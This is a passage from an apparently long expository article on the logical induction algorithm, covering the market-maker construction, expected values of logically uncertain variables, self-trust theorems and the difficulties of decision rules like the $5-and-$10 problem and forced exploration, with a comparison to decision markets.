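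One can interpret the continuity requirement as meaning that a trader sees prices only to finite precision, and that a small enough change in price barely affects its trades. A market needs something like continuity to price sentences about itself accurately, though other versions would work. For instance, traders could see no prices and only sample random truth values, with each sentence coming out true with probability equal to its price.

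With continuous traders, the paradoxical sentences become harmless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each day has a sentence meaning "my price today is below *p*", a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to *p*. For *p* = 0.80, they imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim less than 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Growing confidence makes the claim false and growing doubt makes it true, so your belief ends up too close to 80% for you to tell on which side the scanner will find it. To an efficient trader, each day's price looks 80% likely to be just under the line. Traders would buy if it looked any likelier and sell if it looked any less likely.

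### MarketMaker: prices that one trader cannot beat

The algorithm has three subroutines. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trading strategy for day n and all earlier prices, and searches for prices at which the strategy gains almost nothing in any world.

Suppose the strategy trades in k sentences. Their prices are k numbers from 0 to 1, which together mark a point in a k-dimensional cube. MarketMaker's analysis uses a price-adjustment map from this cube to itself. For each sentence,

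new price = old price + number of shares the strategy buys at the old prices,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. Adding share counts to prices is an odd thing to do, as the paper admits, but it works. The map is continuous because the strategy is. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

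At a fixed point, the adjustment leaves prices unchanged. If the strategy buys φ, the adjustment raises the price of φ unless it is already 1, so the strategy buys only at a price of 1. By the same reasoning, it sells only at a price of 0. Neither trade can make money in any world.

In the simplest case, a trader buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at any price. The map adds 1 to the price and caps the result at 1, so its only fixed point is a price of 1. The trader therefore pays a dollar for each share, which is what the share is worth, and makes no profit.

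Applying the map repeatedly may not find a fixed point, as the double negation trader shows. If φ starts at 0.40 and "not not φ" at 0.55, the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ", and the map moves the prices to 0.55 and 0.40. Applying the map again moves them back, so the prices keep swapping and never reach a fixed point, which here is any pair of equal prices. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

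The coordinates of a fixed point may be irrational, so MarketMaker cannot always write them down exactly. But the strategy's gain in each world varies continuously with the prices, so some rational prices near the fixed point hold the gain to at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. MarketMaker finds such prices by searching through all finite lists of rational prices. It checks each list against every way of making the k sentences true or false, and returns the first list that always keeps the gain within this bound.

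The trader's gains over all days then total less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. This bound holds in every world, including contradictory ones. MarketMaker never uses the deductive process, so logical information has to enter through the traders and the rules for their budgets.

### Budgeter and TradingFirm: every efficient trader in one

Beating one known trader is therefore easy. To beat them all, Garrabrant and colleagues merge them into a single trader and give that to MarketMaker. Simply adding the traders together would not work. If one gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined profit stays at zero, so limiting it does not stop the first trader from gaining.

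Budgeter deals with this by capping losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and applies two rules:

1. If the trader's net worth has fallen to −b or lower in any world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later trades.
2. Otherwise, Budgeter scales down today's trade just enough that the trader can't overspend its budget in any world plausible today.

Suppose a trader with a budget b of $1 tries to buy one share a day of an unsettled sentence at 70 cents. On the first day it spends 70 cents. This leaves it 30 cents in the worlds where the sentence is false, so on the second day Budgeter cuts its order to three-sevenths of a share. From the third day on, Budgeter blocks all its orders. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader whose plausible losses never reach b.

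Traders need different budgets. The buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" in the table above is down $4.50 in the worst plausible world on day 9. A $2 budget would force it out of the market after day 4, before the theorem is proved, but a $5 budget lets it stay in and make an unlimited profit. Nobody can compute in advance which budget a trader will need, so the third subroutine, TradingFirm, runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget.

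TradingFirm also needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can decide in general which programs run in polynomial time. A standard workaround is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, each program runs for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it has produced a valid strategy by then, the trader uses that strategy, and otherwise it makes no trade. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

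Trader k joins on day k, and its copy with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). TradingFirm can compute the sum over infinitely many budgets because, on any given day, there is a computable limit to what the traders could have lost so far. Budgeter leaves a trader's trades unchanged when the budget is above that limit, so TradingFirm can combine all the copies with larger budgets into one term.

A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars before weighting. The weighted limits, b × 2^(−k−b), sum to 2 over all k and b, so TradingFirm can never be down more than $2 in a plausible world. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too, and TradingFirm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. TradingFirm therefore exploits any market that some efficient trader exploits.

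### The combined algorithm

Each day, the full algorithm performs two steps:

1. TradingFirm uses the prices of earlier days to write out its combined strategy for today, as a formula in today's prices.
2. MarketMaker finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world, and these become today's prices.

If some efficient trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gains below $1, so TradingFirm cannot exploit them. Hence no efficient trader exploits the prices, and they form a logical inductor.

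The proof doesn't require anyone to know which traders are good. It also shows that the algorithm gives little protection over any realistic period. TradingFirm's gains stay below $1, and the other copies can reduce them by at most $2, so a copy of trader k with budget b can make up to about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before the contradiction arises. For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of $5, that is roughly $100 million. The limit is finite, as the criterion requires, but a trader far down the list can profit from the same error for a very long time.

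Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves a theorem that sounds similar but is quite different. It shows that for every computable trader there is a computable price path on which that trader never makes a profit. Svozil presents this as a restatement of a familiar kind of argument. Since the trader is a program, another program can compute its next position and move the price against it. For example, a price might start at 100 and move by 10% at each step. If the trader holds one share, then bets on a fall, then sits out, the price goes to 90, 99 and 108.9, and the trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing.

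In Svozil's theorem each trader gets a separate price path. No single path could make everyone lose, because a trader who always holds a share and a trader who always bets against it cannot both lose on the same move. Garrabrant and colleagues can use one sequence of prices for all efficient traders because they require only that no trader's profit grows without limit. Their task is harder in another way, because Svozil's prices are unrestricted, while in their market a share in "1 + 1 = 2" is worth a dollar from the day the theorem appears, and the market can't lower its price to make the holders lose.

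Svozil also proves a converse: for any computable price path that changes every day, some computable trader profits every day by running the price program one step ahead. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has the same weakness. For each day, there is a sentence meaning that its own price that day is below 0.50. A slow trader can compute the price in advance, check whether the sentence is true, and buy or sell exactly one share accordingly. The order's size doesn't depend on the price that goes into the formula, so the trader satisfies the continuity requirement. It makes at least 50 cents, waits until the deductive process has settled the sentence, and starts again. It risks no more than a dollar at a time, and its profit has no limit.

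For every logical inductor, there is a computable trader that exploits it. The inductor still meets the criterion only because that trader is too slow to count as efficient. Without the restriction to polynomial-time traders, or a similar one, no computable market could meet the criterion.

### What it costs

That trader's only slow step is computing the market's price. If a logical inductor computed its prices in polynomial time, the trader would be efficient and would exploit it. Every logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic must therefore take longer than polynomial time to compute its prices.

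The 2016 algorithm is far slower than this argument requires. On day n it simulates n traders, each with its own time limit, then tries price lists until one works. If TradingFirm's strategy involved just ten sentences and prices came in whole cents, there would be about 10²⁰ possible lists, and MarketMaker would have to check each one against 1,024 combinations of true and false. The real search has no smallest unit of price, and the number of sentences grows as traders join. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and give no formula for it, because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers.

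The wait for a good price is a separate problem, and no program can bound it in general either. Suppose a computable rule could give, for any sentence φ and any margin, a day by which the price of φ must be within that margin of 1 if φ is a theorem. A program could then decide whether any φ is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is still too low. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below 1 and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory like Peano arithmetic, so no such rule exists.

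Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis and cannot be run on any computer. Methods that pool many predictors and reward the accurate ones share that theory's basic idea and work well in practice, and logical induction might also lead to practical methods. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest taking a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then finding roughly stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Finding out whether the resulting prices would respect logical patterns required experiments, which had not been done as of 2016.

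Even with more computing power, a user can't control which sentences the algorithm works on. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct the algorithm toward sentences that might imply or refute it. The traders' orders determine which sentences get a price each day, and the traders enter the market in the order of the list.

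## 2016: from prices to expected values

A sentence is either true or false, so its price measures only confidence that it is true. Decisions usually also require estimates of amounts, such as how long a program will run or how much a contract will pay. Garrabrant and colleagues extended logical induction to amounts without adding anything to the market, by computing the estimate of a number from the prices of ordinary sentences about it.

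### Logically uncertain variables

In probability theory, one estimates an unknown amount by the expected value of a random variable, a quantity that takes different values in different possible worlds. The 87,653rd digit of π, however, is the same in every consistent world, and is unknown only because the reasoner hasn't computed it.

The substitute is a logically uncertain variable, or LUV. This is a formula X with one blank, such that Γ proves that exactly one number makes the formula true when put in the blank. That number is the value of X. For example, if X is the formula "ν² = 9 and ν > 0", where ν (nu) marks the blank, its value is 3, and "5X + 1" names 16. Γ has to be able to prove things about fractions and the outputs of computer programs, which Peano arithmetic can do.

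Garrabrant and colleagues give three kinds of example:

- "ν = 0.5" has a value that anyone can see.
- "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise" has a value that nobody knows. Γ still proves that exactly one number fits, because the conjecture is either true or false.
- f(7), the output of a program f on the input 7, may have a value that takes centuries to compute. Writing down the formula is quick, since it only requires copying out the program.

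The second variable has the same value in all consistent worlds if Γ decides the twin prime conjecture; otherwise its value varies between them, much like an ordinary random variable's. The definition covers both cases, so nobody has to know in advance which one applies.

From here on, X is a variable that Γ proves to lie between 0 and 1. For example, X could be a digit of π divided by 10.

### An expected value as a bundle of shares

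To estimate X on day n with precision k, take the average of k prices:

E(X) = (1/k) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/k") + … + P_n("X > (k − 1)/k")].

With k = 4, the prices might be as follows.

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| X > 0 | 1.0 |
| X > 0.25 | 0.8 |
| X > 0.50 | 0.5 |
| X > 0.75 | 0.1 |

They add up to 2.4, so the estimate is 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6.

A bundle with a quarter of a share in each of the four sentences shows why this works. If X is 0.6, the first three sentences are true and the bundle pays 0.75. If X is 0.3, two are true and it pays 0.50. The bundle always pays X rounded up to the next quarter, so its price is an estimate of X with a rounding error below 1/k. Probability theory has the same rule in continuous form, where the expected value of a random variable V between 0 and 1 is the integral of Pr(V > x) from 0 to 1.

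The rule also gives the same result as the earlier calculation for the digit of π. Let X be the digit divided by 10, and suppose the reasoner gives each digit a probability of 0.10. With k = 10, the prices are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0. Their average is 0.45, which corresponds to an expected digit of 4.5.

A more obvious method is to divide the range into intervals, multiply the lower end of each interval by the price of "X lies in this interval", and add up the results. The table applies this method to two sets of prices. The first matches the threshold prices above, and the second might come from a market whose prices don't yet reflect that X has only one value.

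| Interval (above the lower end, up to the upper end) | Matching prices | Confused prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Estimate of X | 0.35 | 1.10 |

The matching prices give 0.35 instead of 0.6 because this method rounds down where the other rounds up, and the gap shrinks as k grows. The inconsistent prices give 1.10, which is impossible for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. An average of threshold prices always stays between 0 and 1, even when the prices are inconsistent, because each price is in that range.

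The market is itself a computer program, so a formula can also pick out its estimate on some later day. If these estimates always lie between 0 and 1, they count as variables of the same kind, and the market can put expected values on them too.

Garrabrant and colleagues increase the precision by one each day, a choice they call fairly arbitrary. The expectation of X on day n, written E_n(X), is therefore the average of n of that day's prices.

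### Convergence, indicators and linearity

For every X, the expectation E_n(X) converges to a limit, E_∞(X). This doesn't follow immediately from the convergence of prices, because the list of sentences keeps growing. On day 1,000 the average includes 1,000 sentences, and the market may have had little time to price most of them accurately.

A lemma that compares different precisions closes this gap. In any consistent world, bundles with precision 100 and 1,000 both pay nearly X, so their payouts differ by at most 0.02. If their prices kept differing by noticeably more than that, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying the cheaper bundle and selling the more expensive one. On late enough days, the expectation at full precision therefore stays within about 0.02 of the expectation at precision 100, which converges because it averages only 100 prices that each converge. Repeating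 the argument with 1,000 or 10,000 thresholds tightens this bound, so the expectation at full precision also converges.

The limit is the average value of X over the consistent worlds, weighted by the limit prices. If Γ determines the value of X, all consistent worlds agree on that value and the limit equals it. The limit for the twin prime variable is 1 or 0 if Γ decides the conjecture. Otherwise it is strictly between 0 and 1, because a logical inductor's limit price for an independent sentence is never 0 or 1.

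The twin prime variable is an example of an indicator, written 1(φ), which equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. If a program can write out a sequence of sentences φ_n in polynomial time, then E_n(1(φ_n)) − P_n(φ_n) tends to 0. For a coherent reasoner the two numbers are equal. Here they can differ, because E_n(1(φ_n)) is the average price of n sentences such as "1(φ_n) > 0" and "1(φ_n) > 1/n", which Γ proves equivalent to φ_n but which are different strings with separate prices. The theorem holds because, in a logical inductor, the differences between such prices tend to 0. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying the cheaper sentence and selling the more expensive one.

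Linearity also holds only approximately. Suppose Γ proves, for every n, that

Z_n = a_n X_n + b_n Y_n,

where a program can write out the three sequences of variables in polynomial time. The coefficients a_n and b_n must stay within fixed bounds, but they may depend on market prices in the way a trader's orders do. Then a_n E_n(X_n) + b_n E_n(Y_n) − E_n(Z_n) tends to 0. For example, if X_n and Y_n are the error rates of two long computations and Z_n is the average of the two rates, then expectations of 0.6 and 0.2 require an expectation near 0.4 for Z_n.

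In ordinary probability theory this is an identity, but a market's prices may satisfy it only in the limit, because the price of "Z_n > 0.25" is set separately from the prices of sentences about X_n and Y_n. On a particular day, the expectation of Z_n could be 0.7 instead of 0.4. The proof that the discrepancy disappears starts from the fact that a_n X_n + b_n Y_n − Z_n equals 0 in every consistent world. The matching bundle of shares is therefore worth almost nothing in every such world, and Affine Provability Induction, a theorem about the prices of weighted sums of sentences, implies that the bundle's price tends to 0.

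### Expectation Coherence

The most general of these results concerns weighted sums of variables. Let B_n be a constant plus a weighted sum of LUVs, with a fixed limit on the total size of the constant and the weights. As before, an efficient program must be able to write out the sequence, and the weights may depend on prices. The lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning, and the lim sup is the highest. Expectation Coherence then states two chains of inequalities:

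lim inf (lowest value of B_n in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf E_∞(B_n) ≤ lim inf E_n(B_n)

lim sup E_n(B_n) ≤ lim sup E_∞(B_n) ≤ lim sup (highest value of B_n in any consistent world)

Suppose a program's outputs always lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Γ may have no general proof of this, but the bounds can be proved in Γ for each input by running the program, which might take far more than n days for the nth input. By the outer terms of the two chains, the market's expectation of the nth output on day n lies between 0.2 and 0.5, apart from an error that tends to 0 as n grows, even if the run for that input has not finished by then.

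The middle terms can give a tighter range. If the limiting expectations of the outputs all lie between 0.3 and 0.4, the expectations on day n end up in that range as well. More generally, if the market's limiting expectations for a sequence of quantities satisfy a bound, its day-n expectation of the nth quantity eventually satisfies it too.

Bounds are often uninformative, as with distant digits of π, which take all ten values. A further theorem covers sequences with no pattern that an efficient trader could use. Suppose the X_n average 0.45, both overall and on any selection of days that such a trader could choose using the prices, provided the selected days are spread out thinly enough. Then E_n(X_n) tends to 0.45. So if nobody can efficiently predict a sequence of very distant digits of π, the market's expected value for the nth digit in the sequence approaches 4.5.

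Expectation Coherence also implies that a market's expectations for provably equal quantities approach each other. Suppose an efficient program writes out variables X_n and Y_n, and Γ proves that X_n = Y_n for every n. Let B_n = X_n − Y_n.

1. B_n equals 0 in every consistent world, so its lowest and highest values are both 0.
2. The first chain gives 0 ≤ lim inf E_n(B_n), and the second gives lim sup E_n(B_n) ≤ 0. Hence E_n(B_n) tends to 0.
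3. The expectation of a weighted sum is, by definition, the same weighted sum of expectations. Hence E_n(X_n) − E_n(Y_n) tends to 0.

For instance, two programs might use different methods to compute the fraction of 1s among the first 2ⁿ binary digits of π. For n = 100, running either one would take more than 10³⁰ steps. Even so, the market's expectations for the two outputs on day n get closer as n grows. This limits how long a trader can profit by buying the quantity under one description and selling it under the other, but both expectations can still be wrong.

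The same argument works for inequalities. If Γ proves that one contract in each pair pays at least as much as the other, its expected payout is eventually at least as high, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. For a single pair of equal quantities, the theorem implies only that their expectations have the same limit.

### Expecting one's own later expectations

An agent that plans ahead has to decide how much weight to give to what it will think later. Probability theory has a standard answer for reasoners who learn from observation. Garrabrant and colleagues take the example of a murder suspect, Miss Scarlet. If e is some evidence that may turn up tomorrow, then

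Pr(Scarlet) = Pr(Scarlet | e) Pr(e) + Pr(Scarlet | not e) Pr(not e).

Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. A detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Scarlet's guilt should be convinced today.

A logical inductor changes its prices for a different reason, namely that it receives more theorems and computes for longer, but a similar rule holds. Let f be a function that gives a later day for each day n, such as n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. Its value must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). Then

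E_n(X_n) − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)") tends to 0,

where the quotation marks show that the later expectation is itself a variable, with a value the market doesn't yet know. If the market on day n gives a 30% chance that its later expectation will be 0.9 and a 70% chance that it will be 0.2, its present expectation should be close to 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. A logical inductor cannot go on indefinitely expecting low values today while predicting that it will expect high values tomorrow.

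The proof starts on day f(n), when the market's estimate of its own current expectation is accurate, so X_n and "E_{f(n)}(X_n)" have nearly the same expectation. If their expectations differed on day n, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades on day f(n), when the gap had closed. Since no efficient trader can exploit the market, the gap on day n must also tend to 0.

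This is still too weak for planning. Suppose the market assigns equal probability to its later valuation of a bundle of goods being 90 cents or 30 cents. The table shows two ways the later valuation could relate to what the bundle is worth.

| Later valuation | Probability | Expected worth in that case, if later valuations are informative | Expected worth in that case, if they are backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
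| $0.90 | 0.5 | $0.90 | $0.30 |
| $0.30 | 0.5 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| Average | | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Both columns average 60 cents, the same as the average later valuation, so both satisfy the rule above. But suppose an agent plans to buy the bundle for 70 cents if its later valuation is higher. The plan has an expected gain of 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 10 cents in the informative case and an expected loss of 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 20 cents in the backwards case. An agent with backwards valuations would do better to prevent its later self from buying anything.

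A conditional version of the theorem excludes the backwards case in the long run. Let w be a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on prices up to the later day. Then

E_n("X_n · w") − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n) · w") tends to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain this with bundles of goods and services. They let w be 0 if the later valuation is 70 cents or less and 1 if it is more than slightly above 70 cents, with w rising steadily in between. Dividing both expectations by the expectation of w gives, roughly, the bundle's expected worth and the expected later valuation, both given that the later valuation is above 70 cents. The theorem makes these two nearly equal. In the informative case both are 90 cents, while in the backwards case the expected worth is 30 cents and the expected later valuation is 90.

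With this result, an agent can put a value today on a decision it will make tomorrow. By linearity, the expected gain from the plan to buy at 70 cents is close to the expectation of (later valuation − 0.70) × w. This product is never negative, because w is 0 whenever the later valuation is 70 cents or less. Waiting to think is therefore worth something, and the agent has no reason to commit to a choice in advance. The calculation assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change what the bundle is worth. If it does, the agent needs expectations conditional on its own actions, which is a harder problem.

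Applying the conditional theorem to indicators gives the result that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust. Roughly, the market's present probability for φ, conditional on its later pricing φ above 0.95, is at least 0.95, even if its unconditional probability for φ is low today. Gödel's work showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for a system of formal proof. In their 2017 abridgement, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's self-trust extends to conclusions it has reached inductively, without a proof.

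This version avoids contradiction because today's market has only what the abridgement calls limited-precision access to later beliefs. Suppose φ means "the price of φ on day f(n) will be below 0.50". Given a later price of exactly 0.50, φ is false, so its present probability should be close to 0. A rule requiring the market to match the later price exactly would give the wrong answer. With a gradual weight like w, the condition becomes "the later price will be extremely close to 0.50", and the answer is roughly 0.50. The same limit applies to a planning agent. The theorem covers a plan to buy more as the later valuation rises through a narrow band above 70 cents, but not a plan with a perfectly sharp cutoff.

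### What the theorems leave out

All of these results are for bounded quantities. They extend easily from the range 0 to 1 to any other fixed range, though one then has to keep track of the bounds. They don't cover quantities with no known upper limit, such as the running time of an arbitrary program, because small errors in price can add up to a large error in expected value. For example, if the market overprices "X > x" by one in a million for every x up to a billion, the expected value of X is too high by 1,000. So a decision-maker who thinks outcomes can be good or bad without limit cannot apply these theorems directly.

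The guarantees are also asymptotic, so a logical inductor can price everything absurdly on finitely many days. If every price is 0 on day 23, for example, every expectation is 0 too, and an agent choosing between two contracts that day would value them equally.

A more technical restriction comes from non-standard numbers. Let m be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and let X be 1/m, or 0 if no such proof exists. Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, so a proof of a contradiction "exists" in some consistent worlds. But Peano arithmetic can check all proofs up to any given length, so in those worlds m is larger than every ordinary number, and X is greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

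The value of X in a world is defined as the supremum of the ordinary numbers that X reaches or exceeds there, which in this case is 0. The expectation of X therefore tends to 0, although the price of "X > 0" tends to a positive number. If X measured how much better one option was than another, the expected values of the two options would converge to the same number, even though the price of "the two options are equally good" would not tend to 1.

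Finally, someone has to choose X. The theorems apply equally to the profit from a contract, the fraction of the population a flood would kill, and the fraction of 1s among some digits of π, and they give no reason to care about one of these more than another. The example with bundles of goods assumes a formula for each bundle's worth. Such a formula may be impossible to write for an agent's utility, and one later proposal instead treats utility as a constant whose value the axioms leave undetermined.

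## 2017 to 2019: choosing actions with market expectations

Suppose somebody has written a formula U for an agent's payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has to choose among several actions. The obvious rule is to compute, for each action a,

E_n(U · 1(a)) / P_n(a),

and take the action with the highest result. Here P_n(a) is the price of the sentence "the agent takes a", and U · 1(a) is a variable that equals the payoff if the agent takes a and 0 if it doesn't. If P_n(a) is 0.40 and the expectation of U · 1(a) is 0.24, the expected payoff given a is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60. This is the action's desirability in Jeffrey's sense. Philosophers call the rule evidential decision theory, because it treats the action as evidence about how things will go.

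The agent is a computer program, so a proof in Γ can trace its computation to show which action it takes. The sentence "the agent takes a" is therefore decidable, and its price can reflect uncertainty only until that computation is done. The rule requires dividing by the prices of these sentences, all but one of which are false.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices conditional on a fixed sentence ψ form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. When ψ is independent of Γ, the conditional prices have all the good properties of ordinary ones. But when ψ describes an action that the agent doesn't take, Γ refutes ψ, and the enlarged theory has no consistent worlds. Traders can profit only in plausible worlds, and from some day on there are none, so any prices would meet the logical induction criterion.

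### Dividing by a small price

Suppose the true expected payoff of an action is 0.6, and the market's expectation of U · 1(a) is wrong by up to 0.0005.

| P_n(a) | Correct value of E_n(U · 1(a)) | Possible estimates of the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.599 to 0.601 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The estimate of 1.1 must be wrong, because the payoff cannot exceed 1. The theorems on expectations guarantee that the error in an expectation tends to 0, but if P_n(a) tends to 0 just as fast, the error in the ratio need not shrink. This normally happens with a rejected action, because its price falls as the market gets better at predicting the agent.

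Conditional probabilities have the same defect. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market whose prices on day 17 do not yet reflect the meaning of "and" for two sentences, φ and ψ. It prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which makes the probability of φ given ψ 1200%. Their definition therefore caps conditional probabilities at 1. It also sets them to 1 whenever ψ has a price of 0, which they call nonstandard but convenient. One can justify this convention by the logical rule that everything follows from a contradiction.

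Setting conditional prices to 1 when the condition has price 0 is dangerous for a decision-maker. If the agent computes an action's expected payoff by averaging the conditional prices of "U > 0", "U > 1/n" and so on, an action with price 0 seems to have the best possible payoff, because all of these prices are 1. The conditional price of "U = 0" is also 1. An action with price 0 need not have been refuted by Γ. In the 2016 construction, all but finitely many sentences have a price of 0 on any given day, so the agent might prefer an action merely because no trader has traded in it yet.

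The agent also cannot direct the market to its own options, because nobody can steer what the 2016 algorithm works on. The algorithm therefore lacks "decision rationality", a property on the 2016 list. This property requires a reasoner to focus on the claims that matter to a decision and to use only as much effort as the decision needs. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program with limited resources could query a partly trained inductor about which facts are relevant to its problem, and occasionally decide to train it further.

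Another property on the list concerns counterpossible questions, which ask what would follow if something impossible were true. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Since the proof in 1994, it has also been correct to answer that 1 = 2. An agent needs the earlier, more useful kind of answer, because a deterministic program comparing three actions has to consider at least two outputs that it will not produce. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a market's answers were probably reasonable while a refutation was still a long way off, because until a sentence is refuted the market has to price worlds where it is true, but they had no theorem showing this.

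### The $5 and the $10

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that the rule can fail at a very easy decision. Each day the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its payoff is the number of dollars divided by 10. It takes the $5 if the expected payoff given that action is higher, and otherwise takes the $10. With some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10.

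One can build such an inductor by modifying the 2016 algorithm to give most of the money to one trader, who deals in conditional contracts. The buyer of a contract on the $10 action at a rate of 0.05 receives U − 0.05 if the agent takes the $10, and the contract is void if the agent takes the $5. Any trader can construct this contract by buying U · 1(a) and selling 0.05 shares of "the agent takes a", where a is the $10 action. The rich trader sells these contracts until the market's expectation of U given the $10 action is close to 0. It also keeps the expectation of U given the $5 action at about 0.5, which is accurate.

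The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes the $5. All contracts on the $10 are then void, so the rich trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Another trader may correctly predict that the $10 action would pay 1, but it earns nothing from this and is too poor to move the price. No trader makes unlimited profits, so the market meets the criterion. The price of the $10 action stays wrong because traders would lose money on it only if the agent took the $10, and the wrong price prevents that.

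This is odd, because Γ can prove in about a line that the payoff is 1 if the agent takes the $10. The variables U · 1(a) and 1(a) are therefore provably equal, so their expectations must converge to each other. They do, because both tend to 0, but their ratio can still be far from 1. For example, if P_n(a) is 0.001 and the expectation of U · 1(a) is 0.00001, the two differ by less than 0.001, but dividing the expectation by P_n(a) gives 0.01 instead of 1.

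In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that the agent will choose correctly in this case if the market must obey propositional logic every day and give price 1 to anything that has a proof. But this fix doesn't help with the decisions the example was meant to illustrate, where the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to generalise from experience.

Another reader, William_S, asked whether the problem depended on the rich trader, and suggested adding traders wealthy enough to keep the price of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that a market's behaviour is hard to analyse exactly, so one often has to consider the worst case, and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones. Adding those traders wouldn't work, because even if the price of taking the $10 is high, the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes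 it.

### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considers making the agent try each action occasionally. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether either action has a price below a small number ε, and if so, takes that action.

As with the sentences about their own prices, the price of "the agent takes the $10" settles near ε even when the $10 looks bad, and an efficient trader can't tell in advance which days will be exploration days.

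With ε = 0.01, the agent now takes the $10 on at least about one day in a hundred. On each of those days the rich trader loses nearly a dollar on every contract it has sold, so it eventually runs out of money. Exploration also keeps each action's price, the denominator, from staying far below ε, so an error in the numerator that tends to 0 still tends to 0 after the division. The agent converges to taking the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

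Exploration costs only about 5 cents a day in this example, but some actions are disastrous even once. An agent that operates the gates of a dam and explores at the same rate would flood the valley about a hundred times in ten thousand decisions. Lowering ε reduces the number of floods, but the agent then learns more slowly and the divisions become less reliable.

### The same requirement in decision markets

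Economists had already run into the need for exploration. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each action and the decision-maker acts on the forecasts. Bets on actions not taken are void. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that such a market can reward dishonest forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company chooses between solar and wind energy.

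| Option | Current forecast: chance of profit | Last expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The company will choose the option with the higher final forecast, then pay the expert according to how much she improved the forecast for that option. A forecast's score is twice its probability for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

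If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind, where she changed nothing, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which she considers worse, and nobody finds out whether her claim about wind was true. By her own beliefs, her solar forecast has an expected score of 5/9 and the old one 1/3, so she expects to gain 2/9.

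Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market makes honest reporting the best strategy for every forecast only if every action always has some chance of being taken. If the company will certainly not choose wind, for example, two experts who disagree only about wind expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can be honest for at most one of them.

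Conversely, if every action has some chance of being chosen, the company can make honesty optimal by dividing the expert's score by the probability with which it chose the action. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the unlikely ones count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. The company may give its preferred option a probability as close to 1 as it likes. But if it chooses wind with a probability of 1%, it has to multiply scores for wind by 100, so the expert's payment depends heavily on chance.

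These results are about scored forecasts, whereas a logical inductor works by trading shares. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version that uses trading and gives the same expected payoffs, although the spread of actual payoffs may differ.

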